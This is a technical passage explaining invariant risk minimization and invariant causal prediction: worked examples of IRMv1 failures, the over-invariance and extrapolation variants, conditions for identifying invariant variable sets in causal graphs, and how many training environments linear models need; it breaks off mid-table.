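IRMv1 was 50 percentage points more accurate than ERM in the test environment. Its accuracy was still four points lower there than in training, so the network probably still used some colour information.

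The gain depended heavily on the settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses them, lists a penalty weight λ of about 91,257 that takes effect after 190 of the 501 training steps. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the search scored each candidate by its lowest accuracy across the training and test environments, whereas the ERM settings were arbitrary. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can come close to the right predictor when someone uses the test data to choose its settings.

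Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in the test environment. But when they picked the run that best minimised the IRMv1 objective in training, it had notably higher test error than a model that always outputs 0. Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence that IRM improves on ERM was limited. He attributes this partly to approximations such as IRMv1 and partly to the labels, each of which supplies only a few bits of information about the mechanism to be learned.

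### A predictor with zero penalty that uses colour

Kamath and colleagues answered the open question with an example that uses no neural network and assumes ample data. The label, shape and colour each take the value −1 or 1, and both labels are equally common. The shape differs from the label with probability α, and the colour independently differs from the label with probability p, where only p changes between environments.

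With the Colored MNIST values, where α = 0.25, IRMv1 with a very large λ selects the right predictor, 0.5 × shape. Kamath and colleagues then set α = 0.1, with p = 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test. This looks like an easier problem, since shape is now the better cue even in training.

Consider predictors of the form u × shape + v × colour, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2p for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The penalty in an environment is zero when

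u² + v² + 2uvab = ua + vb

Only b differs between environments. The equation can hold for two values of b only if the terms with b cancel and the remaining terms do too:

2uva = v
u² + v² = ua

If v = 0, then u is either 0 or a. These solutions are the useless predictor that always outputs 0 and the right one, 0.8 × shape. If v is not 0, the first equation gives u = 1/(2a), and the second gives

v² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²)

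With a = 0.8, this gives u = 0.625 and v = ±0.331. Both predictors use colour and have a penalty of exactly zero. The derivation holds for every value of p, so the penalty is also zero in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues credit the derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.

The solution with positive v shows how the errors offset each other:

| Shape and colour | Prediction | Mean label, training 1 | Mean label, training 2 | Mean label, test |
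|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

An invariant predictor would need the same mean label across each row. In the training environments, the prediction is slightly too high in the first row and much too low in the second. The first row has more weight in the sum because it is more common and its output is larger, and the two errors cancel exactly.

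Since the right predictor also has zero penalty, the error term decides between them. These are the average squared errors, again with the factor of ½:

| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 × shape | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the predictor that uses colour because that predictor has a lower training error, and the result has a larger test error than ERM. The penalty increases the reliance on colour. ERM gives shape a weight of about 0.69 and colour 0.25, and these weights move smoothly to 0.63 and 0.33 as λ grows.

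In Kamath and colleagues' example, adding more environments of the same kind doesn't change the choice, as long as the colour error in each is below about 0.28. Under the original constraint, two environments are enough to rule out every predictor that uses colour. The failure therefore comes from replacing that constraint with a single derivative.

The outputs of ERM, IRMv1 and the right predictor all have the same sign as the shape, so each predicts the correct class 90% of the time in every environment. ERM and IRMv1 go wrong only in their confidence. The extra solutions exist only when a² is greater than 1/2, which means α is below 0.146 (or above 0.854, where shape is just as informative in reverse). For cross-entropy, the lower threshold is about 0.077. The original Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25, was too noisy for this failure to occur.

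When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the new parameters, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. The two had about the same test error, although the exact calculation suggests that IRMv1 would do worse. IRMv1's failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) addresses the two-bit failure by combining IRMv1 with V-REx, a method that penalises differences in error between environments. This can work because, as the table shows, the right predictor has an error of 0.18 in both training environments, while the IRMv1 solution has 0.15 and 0.17. But in the regression problem above, V-REx would penalise the right predictor, because the extra noise in Y makes its error twice as large in the second environment as in the first.

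Kamath and colleagues also found a case where the original constraint isn't enough. Two features, X₁ and X₂, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone. No invariant predictor can use both features. The environments differ in a parameter θ, between −1/6 and 1/3, which controls how often X₂ is 0 and therefore uninformative. The predictor that uses X₁ has an error of 0.47 everywhere, and the one that uses X₂ has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X₂ because its error is lower there. In the worst environment, however, that error approaches 0.5, which is no better than always answering 0. Both predictors fully satisfy the invariance condition, but X₂ is the wrong choice for the worst case because the frequencies of its values change between environments.

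### When the penalty removes stable features

A penalty can also be too strict. Kamath and colleagues took three training environments in which shape differs from the label with probability 0.25, and changed the rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small changes to the colour error. Differences of this size arise by chance in any finite dataset, but they mean that shape no longer has exactly the same relation to the label in all three environments. The only predictor with zero penalty then always outputs 0. For moderate values of λ, the altered environments still give almost the same predictor as the exact ones. Above a certain λ, the predictor abruptly collapses to 0, which satisfies invariance but discards all the image's information about the label.

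Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, study a partial version of this loss, which they call over-invariance. Let Z be the stable features. A subset O of them is over-invariant if

E_train[Y | O] = E_train[Y | Z], but E_test[Y | O] ≠ E_test[Y | Z]

A representation can look sufficient in training and turn out not to be, just as it can look invariant and turn out not to be. For example, if every cow in the training photographs had horns, a detector that uses only horns would have all the information it needed in training. It would still fail on a hornless breed that it could have recognised by its body.

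To test for the problem, Wang and colleagues generated data with eight stable and eight spurious input dimensions. Each stable dimension had a mean of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 5. The spurious dimensions followed a copy of the label that was wrong 30% of the time in training and 70% of the time in testing. They trained networks with IRMv1 and V-REx, then set all inputs except a chosen group to zero and measured the size of the representation. The networks responded much more strongly to some stable dimensions than to others.

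This is weak evidence of harm. Even the noisiest stable dimension has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time, so a network could ignore most of the others and lose almost nothing, in training or at test time. Ordinary training might well produce similar preferences.

Their results on Colored MNIST are more telling, because they also tested the networks on greyscale digits, where only shape can help:

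| Method | Coloured test digits | Greyscale digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.2% | 70.7% |
| IRMv1 | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| IRMv1 + DivIL | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Fishr | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| Fishr + DivIL | 69.3% | 70.4% |

The ERM network relies on colour when it is available, but it recognises shapes about four points better than the IRMv1 network. The penalty may have removed some information about shape, although the IRMv1 figure varied by 2.3 points between runs. A network trained with Fishr, which instead matches the variance of the gradients across environments, recognises shapes almost as well as the ERM network.

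DivIL, their remedy, adds a contrastive loss to the invariance penalty. The network receives two randomly altered copies of each example and learns to give them similar representations that differ from those of other examples, which rewards it for keeping detail. DivIL also sets part of the representation to zero when computing this loss. On Colored MNIST the gains are within the variation between runs, and greyscale accuracy for IRMv1 recovers only 0.3 of the four lost points.

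DivIL improved on CIGA, the invariance method it was built on, by 0.4 to 4.9 points on each of eight graph datasets. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on different kinds of text. Accuracy on the part of the test set furthest from the training data was 54.7% with ERM, 55.5% with IRM and 59.2% with DivIL. The contrastive loss without any invariance penalty reached 57.1%. Since the contrastive loss helps even when there is no penalty to counteract, at least part of DivIL's benefit must come from something other than repairing over-invariance.

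### Penalising environments that are not in the data

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show another way a spurious predictor can avoid the IRMv1 penalty. They prove that if the total training error is at most δ, the squared derivative in every training environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative changes with w. A model that fits the training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. Large networks can fit nearly any training set, and if the environments are similar, a spurious feature may be enough to do so. The penalty could then be large in the test environment, unlike in the two-bit example, so more varied training environments would help.

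Their proposal is to imitate such variety without new data. The idea comes from the work that introduced V-REx: if a quantity is an average over examples, a weighted sum of its values in several environments is its value in a mixture of them, and negative weights extrapolate beyond the environments in the data. The IRMv1 penalty doesn't qualify, since it squares the derivative after averaging. Yoshida and Slavakis square it for each example first, and offer two ways to use the result:

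- mm-IRMv1 chooses the weights that make the penalty largest, subject to a lower limit that may be negative. With two environments and a limit of −1, the weights are 2 for the environment with the larger penalty and −1 for the other.
- v-IRMv1 adds up the penalties and also charges for their variance across environments.

Squaring first stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, so the penalty is positive even for the right predictor if the labels are noisy. In the two-bit example, the new penalty is 0.23 for 0.8 × shape in both training environments, but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the IRMv1 solution that uses colour. The sum alone would therefore favour colour. Only the difference between environments counts against colour, so the extrapolation has to amplify that difference enough to outweigh the sum.

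The first tests used a regression with five stable and five spurious features, in which a number e sets the noise in each environment. The right weights are 1 for the stable features and 0 for the spurious ones. This table gives the average squared error of the stable weights:

| Values of e in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
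| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The middle row shows the clearest success. In the first row, the variation between runs is larger than the differences between methods. In the last row, where the environments are most alike, all three methods do worse on this measure than setting every stable weight to 0, which would score exactly 1. Extrapolation amplifies the differences between environments, but it can do little when those differences are very small.

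On Colored MNIST with a larger network, test accuracy was 64.7% with IRMv1, 66.8% with mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% with v-IRMv1. During the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, while the new methods had higher penalties and higher test accuracy. This fits the claim that networks can overfit the penalty. mm-IRMv1 did better than v-IRMv1 on the regression but worse on the images. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this reversal to the maximum in mm-IRMv1, because in a large network the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes training unstable.

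The gains mostly disappeared on PACS and VLCS, two collections of more realistic pictures. Accuracy on PACS was 75.5% with IRMv1, 75.9% with v-IRMv1 and 72.7% with mm-IRMv1, compared with 76.7% for ERM. On VLCS, all four methods scored between 57.7% and 59.0%.

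## Known causal graphs: which sets of variables pass the invariance condition

IRMv1 and its variants search for invariant features without using a causal graph, which shows how the features and the label influence one another. Given the graph, one can work out which features satisfy the invariance condition. The results are clearest when the representation Φ only selects some of the input variables, so that it can be treated as a set of variables.

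### Parents and descendants

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its children are its direct effects. Its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, and its descendants are its children, their children and so on.

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, analyse a graph with four variables and a label. To make it concrete, let the label Y be the wheat yield of a farm:

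rainfall → soil moisture → yield ← fertiliser
yield → truckloads leaving the farm

The parents of yield are soil moisture and fertiliser. Rainfall is an ancestor but not a parent, and truckloads are the only descendant. Suppose that every effect has size 1 and all the noise is normal:

soil moisture = rainfall + noise
yield = fertiliser + soil moisture + noise
truckloads = yield + noise

In region 1, fertiliser, rainfall and the three noise terms each have variance 1. In each of the other regions, one of these variances is 4 instead: fertiliser in region 2, rainfall in region 3, the noise in soil moisture in region 4 (where some farms irrigate), and the noise in truckloads in region 5 (where some farms store their grain). The table gives the variance in yield that remains after the best prediction from each set of variables.

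| Variables used | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fertiliser, moisture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fertiliser, moisture, rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fertiliser, rainfall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| fertiliser, moisture, truckloads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| fertiliser | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| moisture | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| truckloads | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

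A set fails the invariance condition if its variance differs between regions. In this table, every set whose variance stays the same also keeps the same regression coefficients, which is enough to pass when the variables are normal.

Zhang and colleagues' example has only the first three environments. Six of the sixteen possible sets pass in this example. They are the sets that contain fertiliser and at least one of soil moisture and rainfall.

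### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is the procedure that Peters and colleagues built on the invariance condition:

1. For every set of variables, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given the set is the same in all environments. The test must have a probability of at most α, say 5%, of rejecting a set that is truly invariant.
2. Report the variables that belong to every set that the test did not reject.

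With unlimited data from regions 1 to 3, ICP returns only fertiliser. It leaves out soil moisture, which is also a cause of yield, because the set of fertiliser and rainfall passes the invariance condition without it.

The reported variables are all true causes with probability at least 1 − α. If no environment changes how Y depends on its parents, the full set of parents is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject it, ICP reports only parents, because a reported variable must belong to every set that wasn't rejected.

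This argument depends only on how the test treats one set. It holds even if the test is very bad at detecting violations in other sets, because wrongly accepting one of them can only shorten the list. It also holds if the environments don't differ. With a single environment, every set passes, including the empty one, so ICP reports no variables. With unlimited data, adding environments can only rule out more sets, so the list can only grow.

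The drawback of this safety is that the list is often short. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, including measurements from 1,479 experiments that each deleted one gene. ICP found only eight cause-and-effect pairs, six of which agreed with held-out deletion experiments.

### Which sets pass

ICP's guarantee concerns the variables that all invariant sets share. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes the whole collection of invariant sets, using three conditions:

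- Modularity: no environment alters the mechanism that produces Y from its parents.
- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given the set differs between at least two environments.
- Parent activation: the same is true of every set that lacks a parent of Y.

Under these conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants. In the farm example with all five regions, the invariant sets are {fertiliser, soil moisture} and {fertiliser, soil moisture, rainfall}.

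Only half of the proof is substantive. Modularity makes the set of parents invariant, and adding non-descendants keeps it invariant because they provide no further information about Y once the parents are known. The other half follows immediately because the two activation conditions assume that all other sets fail. Patel acknowledges that these two conditions are not derived from weaker conditions on the graph. They are useful for diagnosis because each excludes a different kind of wrong set. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) divides its conditions in much the same way.

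A minimal invariant set passes the invariance condition but fails it if any of its variables is removed. Under Patel's conditions, the parents are the only minimal invariant set, but other sets are also invariant.

Without region 4, parent activation fails, and fertiliser and rainfall form a second minimal invariant set. Rainfall can replace soil moisture in the set because the relation between them is the same in regions 1 to 3. Patel suggests that parent activation holds if some environment shifts the distribution of each parent given the other parents, provided the shift doesn't cancel out. Regions 1 to 3 shift both parents, since soil moisture varies more where rainfall varies more. But rainfall accounts for the whole shift in soil moisture, so the set without soil moisture still passes. The proviso must therefore exclude cases like this as well as numerical coincidences. A change in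 how soil moisture responds to rainfall, such as one caused by irrigation, rules out rainfall as a substitute.

A set can also pass because of a numerical coincidence. Peters and colleagues give an example in which Y has two parents, A and B, where B = −A + noise and Y = A + B + noise. A's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through B. If the noise in B has the same distribution as A, then fixing A at 0 in one experiment and B at 0 in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set therefore passes, even though the experiments changed both parents.

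Without region 5, descendant activation fails, and the set of fertiliser, soil moisture and truckloads passes the invariance condition. This set also predicts better than the parents, with a remaining variance of 0.5 instead of 1, so a method that looks for the most predictive invariant set would choose it. In region 5, its average squared error is 1.25, compared with 1 for the parents.

Truckloads still don't enter any minimal invariant set, because removing them leaves a set that passes. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) prove in *Invariant Ancestry Search* that minimal invariant sets contain only ancestors of Y, provided that the independences in the data match the graph. Parent activation alone is enough to make the parents the only minimal invariant set, because every invariant set then contains the parents, and the parents themselves form an invariant set.

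Choosing the smallest invariant set relies on parent activation, whereas choosing the invariant set with the most information about Y relies on descendant activation. If no invariant set contains a descendant, none can be more informative than the parents.

The two strategies give different answers on the coloured digits, where shape is the parent of the label and colour is its child. Descendant activation holds because the colour error changes between environments. Parent activation fails because the frequencies of digits and labels are the same in every environment, so the empty set passes the invariance condition. The smallest invariant set is therefore empty, and ICP returns no variables. The most informative invariant set is shape, which is correct. On the farms without region 5, choosing the most informative set is the strategy that fails.

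When there are several minimal invariant sets, Mogensen and colleagues propose reporting their union. In regions 1 to 3 the union is fertiliser, soil moisture and rainfall, which are all the ancestors of yield. This set is invariant, whereas ICP's output, fertiliser alone, is not. But unlike ICP, their method needs a test that reliably detects violations of invariance. On the yeast data it found 23 pairs, of which only seven agreed with the held-out experiments.

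### Descendants that nobody can alter

Excluding every descendant is right for finding causes, but it can discard useful information when the aim is prediction. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies a leader who publishes a prediction rule and a follower who reacts by changing some of the variables. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A customer who installs safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the real one, but choosing a different colour lowers only the prediction.

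If the leader knows which variables the follower can alter, some descendants are safe to use. The stable blanket of Y consists of

- its parents,
- its children, except those that the follower can alter and any that are descendants of an altered child, and
- the other parents of the children that remain.

If nobody can alter the relation between yield and truckloads, the stable blanket of yield is fertiliser, soil moisture and truckloads. Kühne and colleagues prove that it predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment the follower can create. But the follower's choice depends on the published rule, so the two sets may be used in different environments. Kühne and colleagues show that the leader still does at least as well with the stable blanket if the follower wants to maximise the leader's error, or wants a high (or low) prediction and is penalised for changing the variables.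 For other aims, the leader can do better with the parents.

Using the same three variables was a mistake when region 5 was a possible future environment. The data from regions 1 to 4 are the same in both cases, so we can decide whether to use truckloads only if we know what may change later.

Kühne and colleagues also show that the predictor with the lowest worst-case error need not be invariant. Let Y be a fair coin flip, and let the follower choose how a binary variable X₂ depends on Y. A second variable X₁ always equals Y when X₂ is 0, but differs from Y with probability 0.1 when X₂ is 1. The stable blanket is empty, so using it means predicting 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Another rule predicts that Y equals X₁ with probability 1 when X₂ is 0 and with probability 0.9 when X₂ is 1. Its squared error is at most 0.09, whatever the follower does.

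The distribution of Y given X₁ and X₂ changes with the follower's choice, so this pair fails the invariance condition. The follower can make X₁ less reliable but can't reverse its relation to Y. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is optimal in the worst case if, roughly, the follower can intervene strongly enough to make the excluded descendants useless.

### Testing invariance with limited data

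Patel checked the characterisation on simulated data from eight random causal models. Each model had eight variables, three of them parents of Y, and five environments. The table shows how often the test gave each result at different sample sizes n.

| Result | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the parents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| rejects sets with only some of the parents | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
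| accepts the parents plus a non-descendant | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| rejects a descendant on its own | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| accepts the parents and rejects every smaller set | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

If the parents were the only invariant set, the rates in the third row should be near zero. The values in the last row correspond to three, six and seven of the eight models. This row lags behind the others because a single wrong decision counts as a failure, and there are 36 sets of one or two variables to reject.

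The experiment provides less evidence about descendants, because it tests them only on their own. According to the theorem, the parents plus a descendant should also fail. In a separate study with ten variables, the same test detected this violation only 28% of the time, because the parents leave little variation in Y for the descendant to explain. A test that accepts most such sets would also tend to accept harmless supersets, so the proof is better evidence than the simulation for the third row's prediction.

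The separate study compared several tests. A false alarm occurs when a test rejects the true parents of Y, which should happen 5% of the time. The ranges cover three types of relation between Y and its parents.

| Test | False alarms | Detects a missing parent | Detects an added descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| groups cases by predicted Y | 24–50% | 98% | 81% |
| generalised covariance measure | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
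| flexible regression, no grouping | 2–16% | 100% | 86% |
| flexible regression, groups similar inputs | 6–9% | 100% | 28% |

All four tests predict Y from the chosen variables and check whether the prediction errors differ between environments. The test that groups cases by predicted Y had a false-alarm rate of 49% when the true relation was linear. Two farms can have the same predicted yield with very different amounts of fertiliser and moisture, so farms in the same group still differ in kind from region to region. Small errors in the regression then look like differences between the regions themselves.

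The generalised covariance measure also predicts the environment from the chosen variables and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. It rejected the true parents every time in the linear case. Patel attributes this to environments so different that one can almost tell from the variables which environment a case came from. That may not fully explain it, since weakening the regularisation in the regressions reduced the rate of false rejections to 13%.

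Large differences between environments help expose a wrong set of variables, but they also make the true parents harder to test. Soil moisture alone fails the invariance test on the farms because fertiliser varies much more in region 2 than in region 1, and a tiny difference would be undetectable. But testing the true parents requires comparing farms with the same fertiliser and moisture in different regions, and large differences leave few such farms. If a variable is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in two regions and the means are 2 apart, the distributions overlap by 32%. With four independent variables that all shift by this amount, the overlap is only 5%. The support overlap problem therefore also arises between training environments. Outside the overlap, the test compares one region's data with an extrapolation from the other, so it can't distinguish a changed relation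 from a badly fitted curve.

Test errors affect ICP and the search for the smallest invariant set differently. In simulations with 1,000 variables, four of them parents, Patel first selected ten candidates and then tested sets of up to four. At n = 500, the test wrongly accepted an average of 0.8 of the ten single variables, and one such mistake is enough to end a search for the smallest set. At n = 2,000, it accepted none, and the search found exactly the right parents in 38% of runs. Taking the intersection, as ICP does, found them in 25% of runs but never included a false cause. The linear version of ICP found them in 50% of runs, also without false causes. When no environment altered the parents, the intersection was nearly always empty, as it should be.

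The intersection is guaranteed to exclude false causes only if the test accepts the set of true parents. At n = 1,000, the test sometimes rejected that set, so Patel's version returned an average of 0.38 false causes per run.

A poor choice of test can also make ICP miss causes however much data there is. A fast version by Peters and colleagues fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this test misses a clear violation of invariance. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = X₁ + U. The variances of X₁ and U are 1 and 4 in one environment, and 4 and 1 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The pooled coefficient is 0.5, which gives errors with the same variance in both. The test therefore accepts X₂ alone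 as well as X₁ alone, and because these sets share no variable, ICP reports no causes.

Zhang and colleagues instead compare both the coefficients and the error variances. They also avoid testing every set, since 30 variables would require more than a billion tests. For each variable, an optimisation program searches for the most nearly invariant set that excludes it. If even that set clearly fails, the variable must belong to every invariant set and is therefore a cause. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations, so no method can be fast in all cases unless P = NP.

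### Hidden variables

When the classifier lacks a relevant variable, the effect depends on where that variable sits in the graph. Suppose soil moisture, which lies on the path from rainfall to yield, is not measured. In regions 1 to 3, fertiliser and rainfall still form an invariant set. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, prove that, in general, the causes of a hidden variable take its place as parents of the target, provided that no environment alters the hidden variable itself. Irrigation in region 4 alters soil moisture directly, so no set of the remaining variables passes the invariance condition once that region is included.

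A hidden common cause does more damage. Suppose that farmers put more fertiliser on better soil, that soil quality also raises the yield, and that nobody measures it. Leaving out moisture for simplicity,

fertiliser = soil quality + noise
yield = fertiliser + soil quality + noise

Suppose every variance is 1, except that the noise in fertiliser has variance 4 in a second region. The best coefficient for predicting yield from fertiliser is 1.5 in the first region and 1.2 in the second, although the true effect is 1 in both. Fertiliser therefore fails the invariance condition, even though it is a parent of yield and no region alters the mechanism that produces yield. Because the true parents are not an invariant set, the proof of ICP's guarantee no longer applies. Mogensen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that any minimal invariant set of measured variables contains only ancestors of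 Y, but there may be no such set.

A weaker kind of invariance also holds. Subtracting the true effect of fertiliser from the yield leaves a remainder with the same distribution in both regions. But this remainder is correlated with fertiliser, so ordinary regression can't find the true effect. Borriero and colleagues instead use instruments, which are variables that affect a suspected cause but affect Y only through it. In a simulation with hidden common causes, two labels and eight measured variables, their adapted test found the correct parents in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for the ordinary test. They supplied the instruments and specified which effects might be confounded, which helped the adapted test considerably.

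The true effect isn't necessarily the best coefficient for prediction. Using the true effect, 1, gives an average squared error of 2 in both regions. The coefficient that predicts best in the first region, 1.5, gives an error of 1.5 there and 2.25 in the second. The true effect is less accurate in the first region, but its error stays the same however much the use of fertiliser changes.

A hidden common cause can also make additional variables useful. Kühne and colleagues tested this with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and three pairs of light sensors. The label came from one sensor in the first pair, and the follower could alter the readings of the third pair. In the incomplete causal graph available for the device, the stable blanket contained only the colour setting of the light source. But the sensor readings were correlated even at a fixed setting, which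 suggested a hidden influence such as background light. If so, the second pair of sensors belongs in the stable blanket, because it carries information about a hidden influence that also affected the label.

One method averages over the predictive sets of variables that pass an invariance test. Using three training environments and no graph, it selected the colour setting and the second pair of sensors. It had the lowest error of the methods compared, except when the follower had very few options. The follower could substantially manipulate only the predictor that used every variable. Relying on the incomplete graph would have excluded two sensor readings that improved the predictions and that the follower could not exploit.

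## Linear data: how many training environments are enough

In the farm example, a few regions could rule out every wrong set of variables because four variables form only sixteen sets. But if a representation can take weighted sums of its inputs, there are infinitely many wrong representations. The number of environments needed to rule them all out depends on how the environments differ, and linear models are simple enough that this number can be worked out exactly.

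### One spurious feature

The smallest case is the regression problem that motivates the IRM penalty. In it, X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1.

If we predict Y from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1, whatever σ² is. If we use X₂ alone, the best coefficient is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), because Y has variance 2σ² and X₂ has variance 2σ² + 1. If we use both, the best rule weights each variable by the inverse of its error variance. X₁ differs from Y by an error of variance σ², and X₂ by an error of variance 1, so the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. The table gives these coefficients for the two training environments of Arjovsky and colleagues, and for a new one with little noise.

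| Features used | Coefficient of | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| both | X₁ | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| both | X₂ | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The average squared error of any rule aX₁ + bX₂ is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

This is linear in σ², so ERM on equal amounts of data from the two training environments finds the best rule for σ² = 15, which is X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. The table below compares this rule with the invariant rule. In the last column, an intervention fixes X₂ at 100.

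| Rule | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 10, X₂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 8,808 |
| X₁ | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| always 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 20 |

If only σ² can change, ignoring X₂ is usually a bad idea, because ERM has the lower error whenever σ² is above about 0.88. The argument for the invariant rule depends on the last column. Arjovsky and colleagues count any change to the equation for X₂ as a possible environment, including one that fixes X₂ at a million. The rule that uses X₁ alone is then the only one whose worst error is finite. Minimising the largest training error instead of the average gives the best rule for σ² = 20, which relies on X₂ even more than ERM does, so it wouldn't find the invariant rule.

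IRM does find it, and two environments are enough. For a prediction h = aX₁ + bX₂, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when E[h²] = E[hY], which works out as

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

With a single value of σ², the solutions form a closed curve, which includes the best rule that uses both features. With two values, the equation holds for both only if the bracket and b² are each zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 0, which gives the useless rule, or 1, which gives the right one.

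With more spurious features of the same kind, the last term becomes the sum of their squared weights, so two values of σ² still force all of those weights to zero. This may help explain why IRM recovered the right weights more accurately than ERM in an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, which used ten-dimensional versions of X₁ and X₂ and only three environments. IRM was more accurate in all eight variants they tried, some with hidden common causes and some with scrambled features.

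### Spurious combinations that balance

The problem is harder when each environment changes the spurious features in its own way. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification model of this kind, with unlimited data from each environment. The label is 1 or −1, and every feature is normally distributed, with a mean that changes sign with the label. This mean is the same across environments for the stable features but depends on the environment for the spurious ones.

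In this example, there are equal numbers of cows (label 1) and camels (label −1), and a program gives each photograph three scores, for the animal's shape, the greenness of the ground and the cloudiness of the sky. Each score has variance 1, and the scores are independent once the animal is known. The table gives the average scores for cows. Those for camels are the same with the opposite sign.

| Score | Country 1 (training) | Country 2 (training) | Country 3 (new) |
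|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| greenness | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| cloudiness | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| greenness + cloudiness | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The sum of greenness and cloudiness meets the invariance condition in training, although neither does alone. If the sum is s, the odds of a cow are e^(3s) to 1 in both training countries. A classifier that uses shape alone is right 84% of the time in every country. In training, a classifier that uses the sum alone is right 98% of the time, and one that uses both shape and the sum is right 99% of the time, so IRM selects the one that uses both. That classifier is right only 7% of the time in the third country.

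This happens because each training environment adds one equation for the weights to satisfy, and two weights can satisfy two equations. When the variances are equal, a weighted sum of the spurious features survives if its mean is the same in every training environment. A third training country would break the balance if its average scores for cows were 2 and 2, because the sum would average 4 there, but not if they were 3 and 0, because the sum would still average 3.

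Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version for E training environments and d_e spurious dimensions, when the input is a linear mixture of the features:

- If E > d_e, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint, and whose classifier isn't trivial, ignores the spurious features.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using d_e + 1 − E spurious dimensions. It has a lower training error than the right predictor.

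With 100 spurious dimensions, one training environment leaves all 100 usable, two leave 99, and a hundred still leave one. Above the threshold, the guarantee covers any new environment, however extreme its spurious features are. Below it, IRM's best solution can fail in some environments, although it may do well in those that resemble the training ones.

The number of environments isn't enough by itself, as the country with averages of 3 and 0 shows. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that diversity matters more. They take the difference in spurious means, δ, for each pair of environments and add up the matrices δδᵀ. For the two training countries, δ = (1, −1), and the matrix is

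| 1 | −1 |
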